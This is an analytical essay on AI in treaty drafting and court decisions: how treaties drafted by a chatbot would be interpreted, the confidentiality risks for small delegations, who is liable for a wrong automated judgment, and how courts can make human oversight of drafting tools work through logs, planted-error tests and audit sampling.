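Suppose two states adopt ChatGPT's persecution clause and later ask the International Court of Justice whether it covers ethnic origin. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, the court must start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It matters little at this stage that a machine wrote the words, because the states made the text their own by adopting it, just as they do when a junior official copies a clause from an old treaty.

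If the words remain ambiguous, Article 32 lets the court consult the preparatory work, such as earlier drafts and records of the negotiations. If a human negotiator had worked from the UN model and crossed out "ethnic origin", the court could infer that she meant to exclude it. The same inference would be unsafe for a language model, which may have omitted the phrase only because other words were more likely. Deeks and Hollis could not tell whether ChatGPT had drawn on the UN model at all.

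A delegation's private exchange with a chatbot is a poor substitute for negotiating records because, like the delegation's internal notes, it shows at most what that side wanted. A court would have better evidence if both delegations had used the tool in a shared session and kept the record. Asking the model afterwards what a clause was for would not help, because the model was not a party to the treaty.

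Deeks and Hollis also asked ChatGPT about the intentions behind the Warsaw Convention of 1929, which makes airlines liable for an "accident". In 2004 the US Supreme Court held that this word could cover a crew's refusal to help a passenger whose medical condition then worsened. ChatGPT answered that the states party to the treaty would not have understood "accident" to cover such an omission in either 1929 or 2003. It based the 1929 answer on the treaty's purpose, the general legal approach of the time and the state of airline technology. These are reasonable considerations, but they are not a record of what the negotiators agreed.

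A court interpreting a machine-drafted clause should therefore rely more on the clause's text and purpose, and on how the states have applied it since. It should infer less from an odd or missing word unless someone can show that the negotiators noticed it. The states can make this easier by recording, before they sign, what they mean by any clause that departs from their usual practice.

### Help for small delegations, at a price

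Documented examples of governments drafting treaties with AI are hard to find. Public accounts from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe preparation and office work. The Foreign Service Journal's *Leading from the Edge* (2026) reports that ten teams of American diplomats built tools in a six-hour contest, including chatbots for negotiation training. The "second brain" of Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, could draft briefs and speeches, according to Business Standard (2026). WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* describes a model trained on hundreds of peace treaties to look for common ground in the war in Ukraine, but it was built by a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, not a government. Negotiations are confidential, so some diplomats may already be drafting clauses with a chatbot unreported.

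Small states have the most to gain from AI that drafts treaties. Deeks notes that they send fewer diplomats, who often cover several subjects and cannot attend working groups that meet at the same time. Many also work in a language that is not one of the UN's six official languages. Software can translate a proposal at once, summarise the papers from a missed session and draft a reply overnight. It does not help with the corridor conversations where, Deeks observes, much of the bargaining takes place.

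Climate negotiators were enthusiastic about preparing with AI in a project that included Gambia's environment ministry. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) reports that 91 per cent of participants said they gained insights they would otherwise have missed, and that coordination took 60 per cent less time. These figures come from feedback after the sessions and do not measure whether anyone negotiated better terms.

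Deeks warned that negotiators might drop a demand because an AI system predicts that the other side will never accept it, even if their own experience suggests otherwise. A large delegation can ask its specialists for a second opinion, but a small one may have turned to the software because it has none.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem. Suppose an island state asks for 20 million dollars a year for fishing rights but would accept 12 million, and its partner would pay up to 18 million. If they split the difference between their limits, they settle at 15 million. If the partner learns the island's limit, it can hold out for little more than 12 million, which costs the island almost 3 million dollars a year. A delegation reveals that limit when it asks a chatbot for the lowest offer it should accept. Deeks noted that companies that build such tools may gain access to sensitive information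 and could misuse it. The risk grows if the supplier is based in the partner's country, and the island might never find out that its limit was leaked.

Larger states can reduce their dependence by building their own tools. Germany has set up data labs in every federal ministry, which develop AI with the diplomats who will use it, according to Digital Watch's *Networking Session #26 Transforming Diplomacy for a Shared Tomorrow*. A small ministry could run a freely available model on its own computers or share one with neighbouring states, but it would need staff to maintain the model, and it may have to negotiate against those neighbours. Until it has such a system, it can use commercial software to translate and compare public texts, which reveals little, and keep its limits and fallback positions out of the prompts.

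## Who answers for a wrong automated decision?

Someone who loses a lawsuit because of an automated error can't expect the winner to agree to correct it. The loser needs someone who has the power to change the result, or someone who has to pay for the harm. Judges, governments and software companies each have defences against claims over such errors.

Suppose a language model drafts the judgment in the invented rent claim, citing only real rulings but leaving out the tenant's email. The judge reads the draft for a minute and signs it, so the tenant has to pay 3,000 euros instead of 2,100. The landlord enforces the judgment at once. The tenant's bank freezes his account, the first rent payment on his new flat fails, and he owes 250 euros in charges, which brings his total loss from the mistake to 1,150 euros.

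### Six routes for the tenant

| Route | What it can give him | What he has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | A corrected judgment and the 900 euros | That the email was in the file and changes the result |
| Disciplinary complaint | A sanction for the judge, but no money | That she neglected her duty, beyond getting the case wrong |
| Damages from the judge | Almost never anything | That she was not acting as a judge |
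| Damages from the state | In some countries, up to the full 1,150 euros | Usually a very serious error, after he has used his appeals |
| Damages from the supplier | In theory, the full 1,150 euros | A fault or defect, that it caused his loss, and that the law covers such losses |
| Complaint to a regulator | An explanation, or an order against the supplier | That the law on personal data or AI covers the tool |

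Only an appeal can change the judgment. It is also the easiest option to argue, because he can point to page 96 without having to show who wrote the draft or how long the judge spent on it. But if the appeal would cost him 500 euros that he can't recover, and he has a 60 per cent chance of getting the 900 euros back, he would gain only 40 euros on average. Even if he wins, he may need a separate claim to recover the bank charges.

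An appeal works best when the mistake is visible in the court record. In a California case, a mother asked for an order to protect her son from his father. The father's lawyer filed a brief containing invented case law, and the mother's lawyer promptly told the judge. The judge relied on the nonexistent case anyway, as Volokh (2026) reports in *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*. The mother's lawyer could show the appeal court both the invented case and the warning. The tenant, by contrast, had no draft to object to before the judge signed it.

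A disciplinary complaint has to concern the judge's conduct. In the US federal courts, for example, the reviewing judge can dismiss a complaint that only disputes a ruling's merits. The tenant would have to allege that the judge signed without considering the case, which he can't prove from the judgment. Sanctions are also limited, since only Congress can remove a federal judge, by impeachment. After federal judges Neals and Wingate withdrew their AI-tainted orders in 2025, The Washington Times (2025) asked what accountability could apply to officials with lifetime appointments and few outside checks.

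### Suing a judge for deciding nothing

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, tried to hold a judge personally liable for leaving a decision to AI. He sued Mari Parlade, who had presided over his divorce in a Nevada state court. She had rejected five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a heading the local rules require. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips said the heading was there but not in capital letters. He inferred that AI had missed it and that Parlade had never checked.

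That is weak evidence, because although an exact text search might miss a heading in lower case, a language model would probably recognise it, and a strict clerk might reject it on purpose. Phillips also had a poor record in federal court. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) counted at least ten federal cases that he had brought over state court matters, none of them successful.

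Phillips's legal argument was more interesting than his evidence. American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages, even if they make mistakes, act out of malice or exceed their authority. They lose this immunity only if the act was not judicial or they clearly had no jurisdiction at all. He argued that both exceptions applied, because a judge who delegates all her decision-making to AI performs no judicial act and has no power to issue the result.

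Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade* on 12 August 2026. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, quotes the four factors she considered:

- whether the act is a normal judicial function;
- whether it happened in the judge's chambers;
- whether the dispute concerned a case before the judge;
- whether it arose from dealing with the judge in her official capacity.

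Navarro wrote that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function", and the ruling concerned a case before Parlade. Phillips had not alleged that anything happened outside her chambers, and he cited no authority for his claim about jurisdiction. None of the four factors concerns how much thought the judge gave to the case, so immunity applied even assuming that AI had made the whole decision.

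Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, or whether a judge may lawfully delegate a ruling to it. Volokh, who drew attention to the case, stresses that losing parties can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. Other courts are free to disagree, since a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind them.

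Judges have immunity to protect their independence. A judge who decides 500 disputes a year disappoints at least 500 parties. If one in 50 of them sued her, she would face ten lawsuits a year and would have a reason to favour whichever party seemed more likely to sue. An exception for malice would help little, because any loser can allege malice. The US Supreme Court took this reasoning very far in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978). It protected an Indiana judge who had approved, without a hearing, the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl who believed she was having her appendix removed.

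Judicial immunity leaves a gap when judges use AI. It protects a judge's freedom to decide as she thinks right, but a judge who signs an AI draft without reading it has not used that freedom. A legislature could remove immunity in such cases. But to apply that exception, a court would have to question the judge about how she reached her decision, and any losing party could start that inquiry by alleging that she had used AI. Phillips, for example, would have started one because of capital letters. That risk is a good reason to keep the immunity and find someone else to compensate the tenant.

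Some acts fall outside it. In *Till v. King*, decided nine days after *Phillips*, a federal appeals court held that a man suing over an arrest and prosecution had plausibly alleged nonjudicial acts by a judge, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). That exception does not help the tenant, because the tenant's complaint is about a judgment.

Arbitrators have similar protection. In England, for example, the Arbitration Act 1996 shields them from liability unless they act in bad faith. That would protect an arbitrator who merely overlooked the email, but it might not protect one who took a fee for deciding and knowingly signed an unread draft, because she would have been dishonest with the parties about what they were paying for. The Quebec court annulled the award, but annulment does not itself compensate anyone for the wasted time and fees.

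### Claims against the state and the supplier

The state seems the natural party to pay for a wrong decision, because it appoints the judge, sets her caseload and usually buys the software. Australia's government compensated people for Robodebt, but an agency made those decisions. States are much more reluctant to pay for mistakes in court judgments, partly because a claim for damages can become a second appeal.

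German law makes the state pay for a wrong judgment only if the judge's breach of duty was a criminal offence. Italy also lets people claim from the state for a judge's gross negligence, once they have exhausted their appeals, under a 1988 law amended in 2015. Gross negligence includes denying a fact that the case file incontestably proves. An Italian tenant could argue that his email was such a fact. The state could reply that the judge did not deny the email, since the judgment does not mention it.

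A court that saves money with drafting software could probably afford to compensate the people it harms. Suppose the software drafts 10,000 judgments a year and saves two hours on each. At 80 euros an hour, the court would save 1.6 million euros a year. If 1 per cent of the judgments are wrong and each error causes a loss of 1,000 euros, full compensation would cost 100,000 euros, about 6 per cent of the saving. State liability would also spare the tenant from proving whether the judge, a clerk or the model was at fault, though he would still have to notice the mistake and show that it was serious enough to justify compensation.

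Claims against the supplier face other obstacles. The tenant has no contract with the company, and courts in many legal systems are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss without one. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and does not require proof of negligence, but it covers injury, property damage and loss of data, not a wrong court order. It also applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

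The supplier can also blame the judge. If its contract requires a judge to check every draft, the supplier can argue that her failure to do so caused the loss. The more firmly the rules make the judge responsible, the stronger that defence becomes. A tenant could answer that a drafting tool that omits evidence without warning is defective because the supplier knows that judges are busy.

Courts have given little guidance on this. Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026) reports on a lawyer who sued after court officials referred her for discipline over AI-generated errors in a brief. The judge found the officials immune and declined to take up her state-law product liability claims against OpenAI, leaving the company's liability undecided. The tenant might have a more sympathetic claim because, unlike the lawyer, he did not choose to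 use the tool.

### What a party can ask about a secret tool

To prove a defect, a party needs to know how the software works, which its maker may regard as a trade secret. The leading American case on this problem is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's risk assessment tool, which rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years' confinement followed by five years' supervision.

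Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because Northpointe kept the weights secret. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record. He could correct the answers and argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. This gave him some protection, since he could have objected if the report had listed 12 arrests when he had only 2. But he had no way to find out whether the program gave arrests too much weight.

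The court let judges use COMPAS within limits. They may not use the score to decide whether or how long to imprison someone, or as the determining factor in whether a person can safely be supervised in the community. They must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Each report must carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, not individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about racial disparities, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

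A Wisconsin defendant can therefore demand the score, the answers behind it, the warnings and independent reasons, but not the formula. A judge who reads the warnings learns to be careful with the score, but not how far to discount an 8 out of 10. The court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court then repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

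The requirement for independent reasons is also hard to enforce. Loomis's trial judge later said he would have given the same sentence without the scores, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, but a judge who has seen the scores cannot easily know what sentence he would have given without them.

European law gives people more, as the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information that suggested her credit was very good. It said it had given certain data about her equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy for the rest.

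The court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A formula alone would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The company might instead tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the protected information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. A country may not have a law like Austria's, which let trade secrecy override such requests as a general rule.

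In the tenant's case, an explanation of this kind could expose the mistake at once. Suppose he learns that the draft would have come to 2,100 euros if the file had contained notice of the defect. He would reply that the file did contain notice. A language model might invent a plausible explanation, so the supplier should test the explanation by adding a typed copy of the email to the file and running the model again. If the result changes, the blurred screenshot was probably the cause of the mistake.

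The right that CK relied on, however, applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The tenant would first have to persuade a court to extend the SCHUFA judgment and treat the signed draft as such a decision. CK could also start by complaining to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain itself. The tenant's regulator can't supervise judges, so it could at most investigate the supplier. Even CK's case took years. An Austrian court found in her favour in October 2019, and more than five years later the EU court sent the dispute back to Vienna.

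### Must anyone tell the parties?

A party can use these rights only if he knows that software took part. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports a survey by Northwestern University researchers in which 60 per cent of 112 judges had used at least one AI tool, and just over 22 per cent used one weekly or daily. Even an appeal court may not know whether a judge used AI in the case it is reviewing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial* (2026) describes a Texas election case in which the Fifth Circuit noted, in February 2026, that the trial judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in a Texas election case. The court said it was "uncertain" whether he meant the one it was reviewing.

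Whether courts must tell the parties that they used an algorithm depends on the jurisdiction and the tool. Loomis received his scores because they were attached to a report he had a right to see. In the EU, people are already entitled to know about solely automated decisions, and from December 2027 the AI Act will require courts to tell them when a high-risk system helped make a decision. English guidance has not generally required judges to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment.

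One argument against disclosure is that judges don't say which paragraphs a clerk drafted. Disclosure could also encourage people like Phillips to challenge sound rulings. These are reasons to exempt trivial uses, such as spell-checking, but they are weak when a model has selected the facts. A notice that a model had summarised the evidence would give the tenant a reason to look for his email, while one saying only that "AI may have been used" would not help him much.

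### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person who had little control over an automated system can be blamed for a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. News reports focused on human error, but it later emerged that managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

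The judge in the rent claim resembles these operators in that she did not choose the model or design the draft, and nothing in the draft pointed to the missing email. But unlike the operators, who had no reliable reading to consult, she had the whole file, and the law allowed her to reject the draft. If she had time to read the file, she was at fault, and calling her a crumple zone would excuse her too easily.

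If she didn't have time to read the file, Elish's idea fits much better. Suppose the court expects 12 judgments in an eight-hour day, which gives her 40 minutes for each, and this file takes two hours to read. The people who set that target had more control over the mistake than she did, but only her name is on the judgment.

Some experiments suggest that people readily blame the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a person and an AI share moral responsibility, people shift it towards that person. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations. Support software that restricted their choices did not change how much responsibility they assigned to the AI or its developer.

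Other results are less clear. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) measured how much responsibility people assign to an adviser when someone follows selfish advice. Human advisers scored 37.8 on average and AI advisers 35.7, a very small difference. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one earlier experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. None of these experiments concerned judges, whom the public may hold to a higher standard.

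Most court policies still make the signing judge fully responsible, with good reason. Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?*, insists that ultimate responsibility always remains with the human judge. If the judge, the clerk, the court's IT department and the supplier shared responsibility, each could hope that another had checked the draft. A judge who is solely responsible has a reason to check it herself, and the parties know whose decision to challenge.

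The rule can also protect people with less power than the judge. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025), Neals's and Wingate's staff had used the AI tools, but the judges had failed to catch the errors. If only the person who used the tool were responsible, a judge could sign her staff's work without checking it and blame an intern for the mistakes.

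But holding a judge fully responsible has less effect than it seems to when she is immune from liability. In the rent claim, she risks a reversal and some embarrassment, and only if the tenant appeals. She pays none of the 1,150 euros. Giving her a reason to check also helps little if she has 40 minutes to do two hours of reading. Holding her responsible can then hide the decisions of the administrators who gave her that workload, which is the danger Elish describes.

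The person blamed for a wrong decision does not have to be the one who pays for it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. The law could similarly separate blame from payment. The judge would answer for the judgment on appeal and in any disciplinary case, while the state would compensate the tenant and recover the money from the supplier if the software was defective.

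## What would make human oversight work?

Compensating one tenant does not protect the next one whose email the software overlooks. Someone has to catch that mistake before the judgment takes effect, and a rule requiring human oversight does not by itself ensure that anyone can.

### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) name four conditions for effective oversight, which the EDPS adopts. The overseer must have a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair. The judge in the rent claim seems to meet all four. She can refuse to sign, she has the 140-page file, the law lets her disagree with the draft, and she wants the right result. But if she has 40 minutes for a file that takes two hours to read, she will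 still miss the email.

The EDPS therefore places much of the responsibility on the organisation, which has to give overseers time, training and protection from reprisals. Training should include examples of the system's mistakes, because research suggests that people who have seen a system fail are less prone to automation bias. Judges in the Basque Country can consult a score that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner, but they have reportedly often lacked the training to interpret it.

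The power to override also depends on the choices a system offers. Wagner et al. (2025) ask what options, data and time a reviewer gets. A screen with only "approve" and "reject" might suit a bail recommendation but not the rent claim, where the judge may agree that the tenant owes money but disagree about 900 euros of it.

Overriding a draft may also count against a judge, even when it is allowed. If she takes three hours to replace one draft, a colleague who spends ten minutes on each can sign 18 in the same time. A court that counts judgments per week will make the careful judge look slow. According to the EDPS, targets of this kind led Robodebt staff to process debt notices without proper review. A court could give more credit for a rewritten judgment than for an approved draft, though too much credit would encourage judges to rewrite sound drafts.

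Good intentions are also hard to keep separate from an employer's aims. The EDPS cites a European Commission Joint Research Centre study of hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken. Two of these, both about the technology, are that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. A drafting tool that cannot read a blurred screenshot may write a judgment from the pages it can read. Its developers have to build in a check that hands the case to a person, such as one that withholds the draft whenever a page is unreadable.

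The other ten concern how people behave and how they work with machines. The table lists some of them, with the EDPS's examples.

| Assumption | Example against it |
|---|---|
| Automation does not influence human judgment | 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, and their accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| Explanations improve oversight | In a study of 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations with simple explanations led to worse choices of treatment |
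| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group on the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change how the regulator applied it |
| Oversight makes up for a weak system | IBM's Watson for Oncology gave some unsafe advice, and many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge it |
| Overseers are able to do the task | A safety driver was watching television when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |

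The medical examples resemble court decisions more closely than the car example does. The driver had seconds to react, whereas a judge can take an afternoon if her court allows it. Radiologists, like judges, are experts who interpret difficult material, and experience did not protect them in the study.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a more basic objection in 1983, in a passage the EDPS quotes. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If she cannot follow its calculations, she can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The objection applies to a judge who reads only the draft, but much less to one who reads the file, because she can decide the rent claim herself and compare her result with the draft.

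### One judge or a separate body?

Under the AI Act, a court could make the judges who use a tool responsible for overseeing it. Banks examines the professional responsibilities, skills, motives and biases they would bring to the role. She finds the task too big for them alone and proposes a different way to involve judges in oversight.

Judges have some advantages as overseers. They weigh conflicting evidence every day, and secure tenure makes it easier for them to reject a recommendation that their administration favours. But legal training doesn't teach them to test software, and a judge with a heavy caseload has a motive to accept the software's output. Banks's themes also include selective adherence, the tendency to follow a system's advice when it agrees with what one already believes. A judge who suspects that tenants invent defects might check every draft that favours a tenant and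 sign the others without checking them.

Judges may also use their discretion in different ways, according to AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, a description of a doctoral project at the universities of Amsterdam and Tilburg. Litigants would then be treated unequally, and the courts would lose the consistency they hoped to gain from automation.

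*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), a Tilburg University paper, argues that judges should not carry the responsibility alone because they may lack full control over the systems. It calls for dedicated oversight bodies that combine human design with human review.

Such a body could notice patterns that no single judge would. If a tool misses photographed documents in 0.2 per cent of cases, a judge with 300 drafts a year will see the fault less than once a year on average, and may take it for a random slip. A court with 10,000 drafts a year will have about 20 examples. But the body cannot help the individual tenant in time unless it reads every file before judgment, which would make it a second court.

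The two proposals are therefore compatible. The judge can answer for each judgment, while the body answers for whether the tool is fit for use and whether judges have enough time to check it. Writing down this division would help avoid the confusion that comes with shared responsibility. Contini, Ontanu and Velicogna (2024) study how accountability in courts changes when judges adopt tools that cannot be held accountable.

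### Could the overseers threaten judicial independence?

An oversight body that knows which drafts a judge has changed could put pressure on her, for instance by passing that information to whoever decides on promotions. A ministry that buys the software can influence rulings less visibly. If it configures the tool to accept only registered letters as notice, it affects thousands of rent rulings without giving any judge an order.

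Leaving oversight to individual judges would not remove this second danger, because someone still has to choose and configure the tool, and a judge working alone cannot inspect it. The objection is therefore a better argument about who controls the oversight body than against having one.

A legislature could let an oversight body test tools, publish totals and suspend a tool that fails, but give it no power to change a ruling or discipline a judge. Judges could choose most of its members and appoint engineers and representatives of court users to the remaining seats. It would need a budget that the ministry could not cut in response to a bad report. Any setting that reflects an interpretation of the law, such as one on registered letters, should be public so that parties can contest it in their own cases.

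The EDPS describes a similar approach by the scholar Johann Laux, institutionalised distrust, which designs institutions on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Overseers serve limited terms, decide collectively, have narrow mandates and answer to the courts. The organisation must justify using the system and publish tests of how well its oversight works. This may fail if everyone shares the same bias. For example, if the judges who serve on a panel all care most about clearing the backlog, the panel could still approve every fast tool even if its members rotate every three years.

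Overseers need power and access as much as independence. The advisers on the UK exam algorithm could not change its use, and when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, the regulator asked for non-disclosure agreements. The steering group for the English courts controls which tools judges may use, but it would be better for someone else to audit those tools, since a group that has approved a tool has some interest in finding that it works.

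Judges can also be more open about their own use of AI without accepting an outside regulator. In the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, stakeholders supported guidelines for judges to provide transparency and maintain public trust.

### Before the judge signs

Wilson and colleagues complain that the phrase "human in the loop" hides important design choices, including whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human's contribution. A court can settle that question by having the judge record her view before she opens the draft. A short note is enough, such as "2,100 euros, email on page 96 is valid notice." If the figure in the draft is 3,000 euros, she then has to resolve the difference rather than just approve the draft.

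Having the judge enter her decision before she sees the software's draft is meant to reduce automation bias. The EDPS says such a delay can help, and gives the example of radiology, where some clinicians make an initial judgment before they see the system's. It suggests a prior decision for work that is not urgent, which describes most civil claims. But the judge has to read the file first, so the software saves her only the writing. A hurried judge could also enter "claim succeeds" every time and go straight to the draft.

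Auditors can also use the record. If a judge changes her view in 50 of 300 cases after seeing the draft, they can read those 50 files and decide whether each change was an improvement.

A tool can also show its sources before its conclusion. For each point the tenancy statute requires, it might list the relevant passages with page numbers and reveal the draft only after the judge has opened them. Under "notice to the landlord", it would show "nothing found" and "page 96 unreadable", and the judge would probably turn to page 96.

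The aim is to keep judges from relying on a fluent explanation instead of the evidence, but research on explanations is mixed. The EDPS cites one study in which explanations could reduce over-reliance, particularly when the task was difficult and the explanation simple, and another in which they sometimes increased it. A list of sources is easier to check than an explanation of reasoning because the judge can compare it with the file. But the tool still selects the sources, and it can warn the judge only about gaps it detects.

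### Logs, planted errors and override rates

A court needs a log for each case to find out afterwards what went wrong. The log should contain the software version, the draft, the sources shown, the times at which the judge opened the file and the draft, and her edits. If the court later discovers that one version ignored photographs, it can find every judgment that version drafted. The court could also use the log to tell a judge who had the file open for two hours from one who signed after a minute, although an open file doesn't prove that the judge read it.

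Direct evidence that logging improves judgments is hard to find. Logging is valuable mainly because the other checks depend on it. A log also records deliberations that courts normally keep secret, so auditors could work with coded names, and a court could release a log to the parties only when the parties have specific grounds for suspecting that nobody considered the case.

Airport security measures screeners' attention directly with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends learning from it because overseers who rarely see a failure become less vigilant. A court could similarly add closed cases with altered drafts to a judge's queue, reveal the test when she signs, and keep the judgment from reaching anyone. AlgoSoc notes that experiments are difficult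 in courts because a failure can harm litigants. Using closed cases would avoid most of that risk and mainly take up the judge's time.

If ten judges each receive 20 drafts with one planted error apiece and together catch 60 of the 200 errors, the court can estimate its detection rate at 30 per cent, with a margin of about 6 points either way. For a single judge who catches 6 out of 20, the plausible range is about 12 to 54 per cent, which is too wide to justify ranking or disciplining her. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. If they are all invented rulings, judges will learn to look up rulings but be no better at noticing a missing email. Lawyers may also disagree about whether a draft was wrong, a problem that doesn't arise when baggage screeners are tested with planted weapons.

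Override rates are much easier to collect but less informative. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, the EDPS reports. The officers could have been carefully reviewing a good system or uncritically accepting a bad one. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because reviewers may be overriding correct results, as most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did.

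A court should still track the override rate, because variation in it shows where to look for problems. If the rate falls from 8 to 1 per cent just after the court raises its weekly target for decisions, and the software is the same and the claims are similar, judges have probably stopped checking the software's output. If two judges receive claims at random and one overrides ten times as often as the other, somebody should read a sample of both judges' cases. The court should not set a target for overrides, because judges could meet it by making trivial changes.

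### How many closed cases should a court check?

Auditors can estimate how many errors get past the judges by rereading randomly chosen cases after judgment. If a share *e* of decisions is wrong and auditors recognise a share *d* of the errors they see, the chance that a sample of *n* cases reveals at least one error is

1 − (1 − e·d)ⁿ.

With 2 per cent of decisions wrong, the results are as follows.

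| Errors that auditors recognise | Cases in the sample | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 149 | 95% |
| Half | 149 | 78% |
| Half | 299 | 95% |

A sample of 149 cases is enough to show that a problem probably exists, but it gives only a rough idea of its size. If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, the sample will contain about three wrong decisions on average. Even if the auditors recognise every error, finding three is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4 to 5.8 per cent. Estimating a 2 per cent rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 cases. If auditors miss half the errors and find none in the sample, the true rate could still be almost 4 per cent.

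Auditing more cases makes up for errors that auditors miss at random, but not for errors they cannot see. Auditors, like the judge, would find the tenant's email only by reading the file.

Comparing two auditors' findings can help to estimate how many errors both have missed. The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, and says that reviewers are encouraged to think independently when they work in parallel without knowing each other's answers. If each auditor finds 20 errors and 10 of these are the same, each has found half of the other's errors and so seems to be catching about half of all the errors. The sample therefore probably contains about 40 errors, of which the auditors have found 30 between them and missed about 10. The true number is higher if some errors are difficult for everyone to find.

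Errors may also cluster. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims depend on photographed documents, and the court decides 100 of those 500 wrongly. A random sample of 149 claims will include only about seven or eight from this group. If the court suspects a problem with photographs, checking 14 claims drawn only from this group gives it a better than 95 per cent chance of finding an error. The EDPS therefore recommends representative samples, with more checks where the risk is higher.

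It also warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened, and that people outside the sample may get no remedy. When auditors find a wrong judgment, the court should search its logs for similar ones, though it may need new legislation to reopen them. The court could also ask every losing party whether the judgment dealt with their main evidence. Many would complain without good reason, but the tenant would point out at once that the judgment never mentioned his email.

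### What full review costs

The time a drafting tool saves depends mostly on whether the judge still reads the file. The table uses the times from the rent claim and assumes that the judge accepts the draft.

| How the judge works | Minutes per claim | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the file and writes the judgment | 180 | None |
| Reads the file, then checks the draft | 130 | 28% |
| Reads only the draft | 10 | 94% |

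For 10,000 claims at 80 euros an hour, full review saves the court about 670,000 euros, while reading only the drafts saves almost 2.3 million. The difference of 1.6 million euros is the cost of having a person read the evidence. An audit of 299 cases at three hours each would cost another 72,000 euros, about 11 per cent of the saving from full review. Training and the software would add to the cost.

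The American Arbitration Association claims that its AI Arbitrator cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent. If judges' time fell by the same proportion, they would have 99 to 117 minutes for each rent claim, less than the two hours it takes to read the file. Construction disputes may involve less reading and more writing than rent claims, and some of the association's savings may come from administration. But a court offered such a figure should still ask how much of the file the reviewer was expected to read.

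A court that cannot fully review every claim could reserve full review for those the tenant defends. Suppose tenants file a defence in 3,000 of the 10,000 claims. If judges read the whole file in those cases and only the draft in the rest, the court saves about 74 per cent of its judges' time. The 7,000 undefended tenants would rely on the audit sample, and on the court having sent its letters to the right address.
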